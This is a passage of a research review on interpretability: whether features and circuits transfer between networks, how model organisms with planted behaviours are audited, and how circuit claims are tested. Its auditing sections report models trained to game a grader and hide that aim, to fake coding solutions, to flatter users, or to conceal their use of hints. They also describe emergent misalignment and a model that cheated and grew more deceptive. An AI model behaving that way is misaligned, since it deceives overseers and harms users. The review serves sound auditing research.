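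A researcher who finds an interesting neuron in one network should therefore not expect to find a counterpart in another. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the starting weights, and networks that also differ in design or data will probably share even fewer neurons. But even without a matching neuron, the other network may still represent the same feature across several neurons.

### Directions that carry over after a rotation

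If two networks hold the same features along different directions, a rotation might line them up. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with directions that affect what a model writes. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it:

v(word) = Jᵀ × u(word)

Here u(word) is the pattern the model uses to score the word at its output. J is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the last one, averaged over many texts, and the raised T means the calculation runs backwards from the output to the chosen layer.

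Researchers fitted a rotation between pairs of models using 6,000 words, then applied it to 300 held-out words. If the rotation works, pushing the second model along the first model's rotated direction for "dog" should have the same side effects as pushing it along its own "dog" direction, such as raising "puppy" more than "carburettor". Across 17 language models from five families, the two directions' side effects on about 2,500 other words had an average rank correlation of 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in later layers. The correlation disappeared when the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched words.

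Murphy and Brostow stress that a rotation achieved 92% of what the best linear map could, but that figure compares two ways of translating between models rather than translated directions with the second model's own. Much of the agreement may also come from the models' output stage, since a linear map between the output patterns alone reached a correlation of 0.68.

The same method also transferred directions for words from a text model to models that process images. The team took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to one half of an image containing two dogs. Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text, then identified an elephant in that half only. Swaps like this worked in 92% of tests. Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, so the team also tried image classifiers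 trained without any text. In those classifiers, the rotated directions had only about a fifth of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and two-thirds of that effect also applied to related categories.

A direction that helps detect a concept in another model may be less useful for changing that model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared these two uses in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between the models, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

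When used as detectors, or probes, the transferred directions kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the model's own probe scores 0.90, a transferred probe that scores 0.84 keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%. Directions used for steering kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. The difference was often small or uncertain, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the team had set in advance. Still, the evidence for using a transferred direction is somewhat better for monitoring a second model than for changing its behaviour.

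How well a steering direction transfers also depends on the concept and the pair of models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful steering with directions transferred within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred directions made a model reply in some languages but not others, and worked less well for instructions about format. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that directions translated by rotation scored an average of 5.6 points lower than a model's own directions on a measure of steering.

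### One set of features for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one sparse autoencoder for four language models, instead of translating features after training. The models have about 1 billion weights each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of features. Training rewards the system for activating the same features in every model on the same text, and for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features.

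The shared autoencoder explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate autoencoders did. Training encouraged the models to use the same features, so agreement in when those features activate is weak evidence that the models are naturally similar. The features' meanings are better evidence, because training did not use descriptions. When a description clearly fitted a feature in one model, it usually fitted the same feature in the others, although only a minority of features had such a description.

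The features' roles in computation matched less well. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each feature reflects the input and how much it influences the output. The average correlations between models were 0.52 and 0.48 for these scores. A researcher could therefore reuse the label "legal citation" for a feature in another model, but would have to test again whether suppressing that feature has the same effect.

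### Clocks and pizzas

Two models can use the same features in different circuits. This happens in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for this task in networks that represent numbers as points on a circle.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points. If a and b have angles A and B, it multiplies their coordinates:

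cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

These are the coordinates of the answer. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The part in the last brackets depends only on the sum, so it determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and both midpoints lie towards 3. The pair 9 and 9 also gives 6, because 18 wraps round to 6, but its midpoint is at 9, on the opposite end of the same line. The network can recognise the line by taking absolute values, which treat both ends alike.

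With the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, a network's confidence on any one circle depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The midpoint of 2 and 4 is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 1 and 5 is only halfway. The midpoint of 12 and 6, which also add up to 6, is exactly at the centre and gives no direction. A network can make up for this weakness by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

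Zhong and colleagues found that small transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks combined several versions of these algorithms. Someone who had studied only a clock network would be right to expect circles in a pizza network, but would not find the step that multiplies coordinates.

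Chughtai and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to other mathematical groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining them. The ways to rearrange five objects form a group, for example, because one rearrangement followed by another gives a third. They proposed that networks turn each element into a matrix ρ, multiply the matrices for a and b, and score each possible answer c by

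score(c) = trace(ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because c⁻¹ then cancels the combined effect of a and b. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Networks with different starting weights differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. This was the evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a general method but not its details.

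Researchers disagree even about the general method these networks use. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) examined similar networks and concluded that they sort elements into subsets of the group instead of multiplying matrices. A comparison of circuits is unreliable if the explanation of any of them is wrong.

### Circuits in language models

Networks trained on ordinary text might have less freedom than these toy networks, since the same weights have to serve many tasks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, including the circuit that chooses the right name in texts like the one about Mary and John. The attention heads in this circuit sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.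 Larger models used more components for the same tasks.

These results support using a small model to find out which jobs a circuit performs, such as detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. A larger model may do those jobs in different heads, and may use more than one head for each. All the models also came from one family with a shared design and training data. DistilGPT-2's failure on this task suggests that even a closely related model may have lost the circuit.

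For larger models, the best evidence is the Dallas example, in which both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B go through an intermediate Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues traced this step in Haiku with transcoder features, while Arora and colleagues traced it in Llama with neurons. The match therefore shows that the models share an intermediate step, but not that they share the same connections.

Networks may also develop a similar structure in different ways. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four small models with different starting weights had very similar large-scale organisation, including a distinct structure for handling spaces. That structure went through different stages in different models. A finding about the finished network may therefore transfer to another network even if a finding about how it developed does not.

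The table sorts these results by what differed between the networks:

| Difference between networks | What carried over | What did not, or only partly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Large-scale organisation and a few per cent of neurons | Most neurons, and the matrices used for group tasks |
| Size, within one family | The algorithm for choosing a name | Which heads carry it out, and how many |
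| Design and data | Probes, many word directions and the Texas step | Steering strength, features' effects and the algorithm for modular addition |
| Text or images | Broad categories | Fine distinctions and most of the steering effect |

### When one network descends from another

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so more findings should carry over between the two than between separately trained networks. Ognev and colleagues added the chat version of one of their Llama models to the shared autoencoder by training only a new encoder and decoder, leaving the features and their descriptions unchanged. Reconstruction was as good as with an autoencoder made for the chat model alone. Six features chosen for their clear meanings also responded to the same kinds of text in both models. But the new encoder could compensate for changes in the model, so these results don't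 show that the base model's encoder would have worked unaltered.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied cross-layer transcoders fitted to the original Gemma 3 1B to a fine-tuned version of the model, without retraining them. They had fine-tuned the model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing explanations that never mentioned the hints. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They inferred that fine-tuning had added new computation wherever the transcoders reconstructed the fine-tuned model much less accurately than the original.

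The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features in earlier layers were also active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar suggest that these features may belong to a circuit for hiding the use of hints. The pattern of mismatch was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). They take this as proof that the model hides its use of hints in the same way regardless of the hints' content.

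A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning also changed the answer format, which would affect both sets of prompts alike. Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that the transcoders could not distinguish reading the hint from harmless format changes, and that about a tenth of the mismatch was specific to hints. The mismatch is therefore good evidence of where the fine-tuned model differs from its parent model, but not of what the new computation does. Fine-tuning a second copy of Gemma on the same answer format, without hints, would show how much of the mismatch comes from format alone.

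## Do planted behaviours look like naturally learned ones?

Singhal and Kumar's fine-tuned Gemma is a model organism, because they trained it to show the behaviour they wanted to study. The training also changed its answer format, which made the differences inside the network hard to interpret. Most model organisms have a similar problem, because training that plants a behaviour also changes the network in other ways. A finding about those other changes won't transfer to a model that learned the behaviour in ordinary training.

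### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

Auditing tools have still had some of their clearest successes on model organisms. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

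One game with one organism can't show which tools work in general, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 organisms and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours to plant, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems.

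The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some organisms learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way. All the organisms then received an instruction saying they were PRISM-4. At first they often described their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. A mild version of this training only showed them examples of unrevealing answers, while a strict version also penalised revealing ones. This produced 56 organisms, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two hiding methods.

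The agent could chat with an organism and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the organism continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that look inside the network helped less, and their effect depended on the training. On organisms trained on documents and hidden with the mild method, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On organisms hidden with the strict method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Averaged over all the tools, success was 51.3% for the easiest type of organism and 22.2% for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours and came from the same network.

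Some of the failures were the agent's fault, so a low score can mean that the investigator used a good tool poorly. In one organism that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features about governance and regulation led the agent to the answer in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. In an organism that faked coding solutions, the features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

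Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of organism is closest to a future deployed model in how hard it is to audit. They suspect that all 56 may be too easy to audit, because behaviours that emerge in ordinary training may be spread more thinly through the network than planted ones.

### One direction for many kinds of bad advice

Hubinger and colleagues recommended inducing the same behaviour in several ways to test whether one explanation holds for all of them. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later teams got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The case is especially useful because researchers planted only the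 narrow fault, and the general malice developed without direct training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on various kinds of incorrect advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

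One explanation is that the original network already represents a reckless or malicious speaker, and fine-tuning only makes this representation more active. Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the unmodified model on the same response twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay along similar directions.

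Nadaf then removed the directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Three organisms that another team had trained on different kinds of bad advice had also shifted in nearly the same direction, scoring 0.90 on a measure of how much of the shift they shared, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

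This is good evidence that the directions can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they are the whole mechanism. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked all reckless speech. When Nadaf removed them from an organism that had finished training, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

Organisms may share components as well as directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each organism into the original model and measured how far this moved the original towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three organisms. The table shows how often the organisms gave misaligned answers when the team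 replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts. The medical organism kept more than half of its misalignment, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it.

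All three organisms in each of these two studies started from the same network and learned from data in the same format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the format matters a great deal. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several organisms made from one Olmo model. The direction for medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one for financial advice, but was essentially unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). In a Qwen model, the direction for medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction for the same content rewritten as computer code.

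The difference also showed up in interventions. The Olmo organism trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%. Someone who had studied only the insecure-code organism would have proposed removing that organism's direction instead, which raised the rate to 15.28%.

These results don't rule out a shared feature like the one in GPT-4o. A direction averaged over a whole organism mixes everything that changed, and two organisms could share one feature while differing in many others. The OpenAI team's code-trained model did have the most unusual pattern of active features. But even a shared feature may reflect the way researchers make organisms. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models and found that emergent misalignment appears after a model has almost finished learning the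 narrow task. They regard it as an avoidable result of overtraining. If they are right, the mechanism may be common among organisms and rare among carefully trained deployed models.

### Traces of narrow training

Training on a single subject can also leave easily read traces that have little to do with how a behaviour works. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured these traces in 33 organisms made from seven models. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to like cats.

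They ran each organism and the network it came from on 10,000 ordinary web texts and looked at only the first five tokens of each. For each of those positions, they calculated

average difference = average over texts of (organism's activations − original's activations)

The texts had no connection to the planted behaviour, yet the average difference often revealed which subjects set it off. If an organism had learned to respond only to those subjects, the average difference should carry little information about them. The team inserted the differences into a simple prompt and read off the words the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The team also used the differences to steer the organisms. One trained on risky financial advice then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

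An AI agent given these words and the steered answers identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms when it could ask the models five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent without this information identified the aim for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to leave such traces. Minder and colleagues found little or none when they applied the method to models trained broadly for conversation. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a network can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of an organism's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original network's values. The organisms then predicted their own fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting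 ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. The third, a Gemma model, did not, possibly because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement did damage.

If overfitting causes the traces, more varied data should weaken them. The team added web text to the documents that taught false facts, and even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer identify the aim of the fine-tuning. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably the smallest Llama model and to a lesser extent the Qwen and Gemma models.

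These are the kind of traces that could let a tool pass a test on an organism and then fail on a deployed model.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Organisms are hard to compare when some show their behaviour more strongly than others, because a stronger behaviour is easier to find with any tool. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: believing false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

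In six of their seven training methods, they further trained a finished model on demonstrations, invented documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair is a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely. The seventh method was meant to resemble ordinary training. OLMo's training data is public, so they could take the preference pairs its developers had used, alter some to favour the planted behaviour, and rerun that whole stage of training.

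To match the organisms, the team measured

expression rate = answers that show the behaviour / answers to prompts that should trigger it

The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. On new prompts, nearly all were within six percentage points of the organism made by the seventh method. The behaviour appeared where it shouldn't in 0.14% of answers on average. The team also had a language model guess each organism's planted behaviour from its ordinary answers. The guesses were fairly accurate for the OLMo organisms that had learned about submarines from documents, so the team left these and the equivalent Gemma organisms out of the main comparison.

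The team made 61 organisms, including those it left out of the main comparison, and tested several tools on them, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that relied on the oracle's answers identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. Its success rate varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one behaviour easy to read could make another hard to read. The only consistent pattern was that organisms made by altering OLMo's own training stage were usually among the hardest. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the results.

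The team then distilled the organisms into 96 students. Each student learned from the answers of a teacher built on the other model, so an OLMo organism taught a Gemma student and the reverse. The students showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers did, but they were much harder to read:

| Organisms | Behaviour identified with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
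| Distilled students, all | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which show the behaviour in the teacher's normal style. This would make distilled students a demanding test for auditing tools, but not necessarily a realistic one, because few deployed models acquire their faults by training on the outputs of a model in which researchers planted them.

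Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons of OLMo organisms using the activation oracle, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Matching expression rates may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiment, the team kept the amount of fine-tuning data the same as they added web text, so the planted facts became weaker and should have left weaker traces. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training until the mixed organisms showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones, which may also have restored some of the traces.

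This can't be the whole explanation, because the traces in the earlier Qwen and Gemma organisms faded even though the false facts weakened only a little. The earlier experiment also used different tools to read its organisms, all of which were trained on documents. The effect of mixing seems to depend on the type of training. Among the distilled students, mixing lowered the oracle's success by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

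The tools also worked best when they could compare an organism with the network it came from. Many deployed models have no reference network that would isolate the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

### Damage that hides a behaviour

A narrow training method can also make a behaviour harder to find, by damaging the rest of the network. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues turned their requirements for a realistic organism into measurements:

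- How often does the behaviour appear when the trigger is present, and how often when the same prompt lacks it?
- How well does the organism answer exam questions and hold a conversation, compared with the original?
- Can a language model tell the organism's written reasoning on maths problems from the original's? An accuracy of 50% means that it can't.
- How many of the words decoded from the average activation difference, as in Minder and colleagues' method, reveal the purpose of the training?

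The team applied these tests to 80 organisms from a published collection called Pando, each of which uses a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms scored 85.7% as high as the original model on conversation but only 46.7% as high on natural reasoning. When asked to explain a decision, one organism gave no reasons, because it had learned to answer with a single word. An auditor might conclude that questioning a model is useless and that only internal tools can find such a rule. When the team planted the same rules with preference pairs instead, most of the lost quality returned.

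They found similar damage among the model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained. Two of the models trained on false facts about cake baking stated them equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of the two also repeated itself over and over in ordinary conversation. Measuring only how often they stated the false facts would not have revealed this difference.

The logit lens converts a network's activations at an intermediate layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Across 19 of the OLMo organisms, it revealed more about the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of the original network's abilities. The amount it revealed had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on exam questions, 0.61 with conversation quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning.

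The two studies measure realism differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that more realistic training often makes behaviours harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues made the training process more like a developer's, which removes some of the traces that reveal a behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the finished organism resembled the original network. If the network is damaged, noise may make a real signal hard to see. Both effects could occur in the same organism. The tools also differ, since Szablewski and colleagues' pattern was clearest with activation oracles and steering, while Wang and colleagues' result concerns the logit lens.

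The correlations also come from only 19 organisms and three behaviours, so they may partly reflect the training methods. For example, training on documents left strong traces in the cake-baking organisms. If that training also did little harm to their general abilities, the organisms closest to the original would be easy to read because of those traces, not because they were realistic.

A larger test by the same team gave mixed results. They trained a Llama model to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and examined 163 versions that reliably showed one of three biases. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Among versions with the racial bias, the lens revealed more about the bias in those with more accurate medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among versions biased by the patient's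 sex, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). Closeness to the original therefore affects what a tool can find, but not always in the same direction.

The team recommends moving an organism's weights part of the way back towards the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

If a weight was 1.0 in the original and 1.5 in the organism, setting q to 0.8 gives a new value of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4. In one organism whose treatment choices depended on the patient's age, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before, while medical accuracy and natural reasoning improved as the weights moved back toward the original.

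They advise against mixing in conversation data, although Minder and colleagues had recommended something similar. Mixing made the organism's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. With one set of conversations, the share of reasoning written as bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. Their unmixed medical organisms also had almost no readable trace in their activations, so there was nothing for mixing to remove.

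These measurements all use the original network as the standard, rather than a model that learned the same behaviour naturally. But ordinary training may change a network a great deal while a behaviour develops. An organism could score perfectly on all of them and still produce its behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary training would never create.

### Misbehaviour that researchers did not plant

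A few studies have examined models whose faults came from their developers' own training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the religious movement Falun Gong, but they sometimes give correct ones, which shows that they have the knowledge. The team used 90 questions on 12 topics to compare methods for getting true answers and for detecting false ones.

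Asking a censored model to classify its own answers detected false ones almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Even probes trained on statements unrelated to the censored topics did about as well by reading the model's activations, and with less compute. So researchers can read at least one internal signal of truthfulness in a model that none of them had prepared for such a test.

One of the best methods for getting true answers from the censored models was to have them continue plain text outside the chat format. The most successful tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on organisms was also based on this method. This is encouraging for using organisms to develop auditing methods, but the match is loose. On the organisms, the method worked mainly where the behaviour came from documents. The agent also didn't know what it was looking for, whereas the researchers studying the censored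 models already knew which subjects to ask about.

The censorship is also natural only in a limited sense, since developers presumably trained for it on purpose, though as part of a much broader process. A working probe doesn't identify the mechanism behind the false answers.

In the same study, the team considered using a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a Llama model, but found that it gave false answers much less often than DeepSeek-R1, possibly because the Llama model had never been censored. Anyone using the distilled model as a surrogate to study how DeepSeek-R1 censors its answers would have seen much less of that behaviour.

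Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a case closer to accidental misbehaviour, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it was more deceptive than before, and the toxic persona feature, which was found in organisms trained on bad advice, was more active in it. The feature's activity therefore also rose with a different fault, learned under more realistic conditions. This supports using the feature as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the feature caused the cheating or the deception.

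They also found that a version of GPT-4o for internal use, trained never to refuse a request, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it. They think this was probably an unintended generalisation from its training.

A fault like this one would let researchers compare planted and naturally learned versions of the same behaviour in the same network, a comparison that is still missing. They would start from a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared and plant the fault in it by several methods, matching how often it occurs. They would also train a control on similar data without the fault, to identify changes caused by the format or the amount of training. After finding a mechanism in these model organisms, they would ablate the same features or heads in the model that developed the fault naturally. If its behaviour changed as the organisms' did, the planted mechanism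 would be a good guide to the natural one. If the ablation worked only in the organisms, even a close match in behaviour, starting network and frequency would not have been enough to make the planted mechanism a good guide.

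## What tests on the original network can show

Researchers can test a mechanism found in any surrogate by predicting what will happen if they change the same feature or component in the original network, and then making the change. For example, they might find a mechanism in a model organism and then ablate it in a naturally trained model.

### Turning a circuit into a prediction

Suppose an attribution graph shows feature A activating feature B, which promotes a word, while feature C promotes the same word by a separate route. If the original network works this way, suppressing A there should weaken B and make the word less likely, but leave C roughly unchanged.

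A transcoder's features are not components of the original, so researchers have to translate a change in a feature into a change in a layer's output:

new output = original output + (new activity − old activity) × decoder pattern

To change a feature's activity from 2 to −2, researchers subtract four times its pattern from the layer's output. The rest of the output stays the same, including whatever the transcoder failed to capture.

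Cross-layer features need more care because they write to many layers. A change to an earlier layer may already have altered a later layer's output, so adding the feature's change at every layer could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold the layers at those values. After that range, the network runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay fixed.

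The team tried this on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". The graph had two parallel routes to the answer, one from the words "plays" and "sport" and one from the name. Suppressing the features on either route sharply reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but changed the features on the other route much less, as expected from the graph.

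A prediction from the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also held. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the pathway for the last digit and left the pathway for the sum's rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91, which counts against the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That explanation fits the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 ends in 2. An explanation formed after seeing a result therefore needs to be tested with a new prediction.

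Suppressing features can also change an answer just by damaging the network. A stricter test replaces one concept with another. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features for Earth, which they had found in a separate circuit. Later features and the model's answer then became related to Earth, which damage alone would be unlikely to cause.

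### How well attribution graphs predict

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to succeed. If the graph has a positive arrow directly from A to B, and researchers subtract A's decoder pattern while keeping attention fixed, B's input has to fall. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they get this effect "for free", so researchers learn more by checking whether the features and words that depend on B also change as predicted.

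To measure this more broadly, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the downstream features changed in the original network. The graphs' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. Direct arrows probably account for some of this agreement. In a separate comparison, a feature's total influence on the output, including indirect routes, predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct connection to the output did, so the indirect routes in the graphs also contain information about the original network.

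The team also made the same small changes in the original and in the local replacement model, then compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could be far off, especially with the largest transcoders. The team suspects this is because the local replacement model keeps its scaling factors fixed, whereas the original adjusts them when its activity changes. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

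A graph is therefore a better guide to what happens in the next layer or two than to what happens ten layers later. If a claim depends on a long chain of features, researchers should test each link separately.

These figures look worse than the results of the team's case studies, partly because the case studies were easier tests. The researchers usually changed several features together and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often pushed features well below zero. In the example about the National Digital Analytics Group, suppressing a feature for writing "A" had little effect at a strength of −1 but a clear one at −5. Such strong suppression may be reasonable if a feature captures only part of a mechanism. But the freedom to choose the strength and the layers gives an incorrect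 graph more chances to appear correct. Researchers can avoid this by making those choices on one set of prompts and testing on another.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which researchers use the same ablations both to find a circuit and to validate it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of ablating a circuit with that of ablating the same number of random components.

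The forecast and the test also have to use the same kind of change. Suppose a connection carries a signal of 5, its typical signal is 4, and each unit adds 2 to the output. Setting the signal to zero lowers the output by 10, but setting it to its typical value lowers it by only 2. *FlyHack* (2026) examined this in an artificial visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. The researchers changed one connection at a time and compared the effects with estimates from two common attribution methods. The methods ranked important connections highly whichever kind of change they assumed, but their estimates of effect size were meaningful only for the kind of change they were built for.

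### Swapping values between two inputs

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it represents, and probes can detect information that the network never uses. Interchange interventions address both problems. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace the activity of some components with their activity on a source input. If those components represent a particular intermediate result, the output should change as if only that result had come from the source.

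*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. Given the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If researchers have correctly located where it represents the sum of the first two numbers, and they replace that value with the one it computes for (4, 5, 6), the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

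The same method can decide between the two accounts of the small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). On the two-step account, which is correct, the first layer checks each pair of inputs and the second combines the results. On the one-step account, which the cross-layer transcoder learned, the answer comes directly from the four inputs. Take (1, −1, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 1, −1) as the source, and move only the result for c XOR d:

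| Run | a XOR b | c XOR d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
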